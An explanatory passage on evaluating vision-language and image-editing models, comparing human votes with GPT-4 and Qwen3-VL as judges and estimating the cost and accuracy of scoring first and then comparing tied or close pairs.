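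The surviving answers are then compared with the models' answers as if they came from another model. This gives the comparisons a fixed standard, which ordinary pairwise votes lack. Bitton and colleagues collected 5,000 forced-choice votes, five for each of 1,000 comparisons. LlamaAdapter-v2 did best against the reference answers, but won only 27.4% of the time.

For later models, a text-only version of GPT-4 replaced the voters and read the caption instead of the image. Using captions saved image tokens, but GPT-4 couldn't check details that the caption left out. By September 2023 it had judged 31,735 pairs in both orders, which took 63,470 queries. It matched the voters in 93% of cases where all five had agreed. Yet LlamaAdapter-v2's win rate against the reference fell from 27.4% with human voters to 14.1% with GPT-4. GPT-4 had written the references, and Bitton and colleagues suspect that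 it prefers answers like its own.

An evaluator can also score every answer first and then compare only those with close scores. For a single pair of answers, this doesn't reduce the number of model calls. In GenArena's test on edited images, Qwen3-VL 8B gave both answers the same score in 23.5% of pairs. At that rate, scoring both answers, then comparing them in both orders if they tie, takes an average of 2.47 calls per pair, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 2.

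With many models, each mark is used in many pairs. If 23.5% of pairs tie and only those are compared directly, evaluating 14 models on 1,948 prompts takes about 110,600 judgements, 31% of the full round-robin. But comparing only the tied pairs can't correct pairs in which the marks favoured the worse image, which made up 18.2% of GenArena's test. If Qwen3-VL judged tied pairs as accurately as pairs in general, the combined method would be right about 78% of the time, compared with 83.7% for comparing every pair.

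A version that needs fewer judgements ranks the models by their marks, then compares only neighbours whose average marks are too close to separate. If there are four such pairs among the 14 models, the total is 42,856 judgements, 12% of the round-robin. A bias in the marks, such as a preference for long answers, could put a model so far from its true rank that it is never compared with the models it should be. A few hundred comparisons between randomly chosen models would help to reveal such errors.
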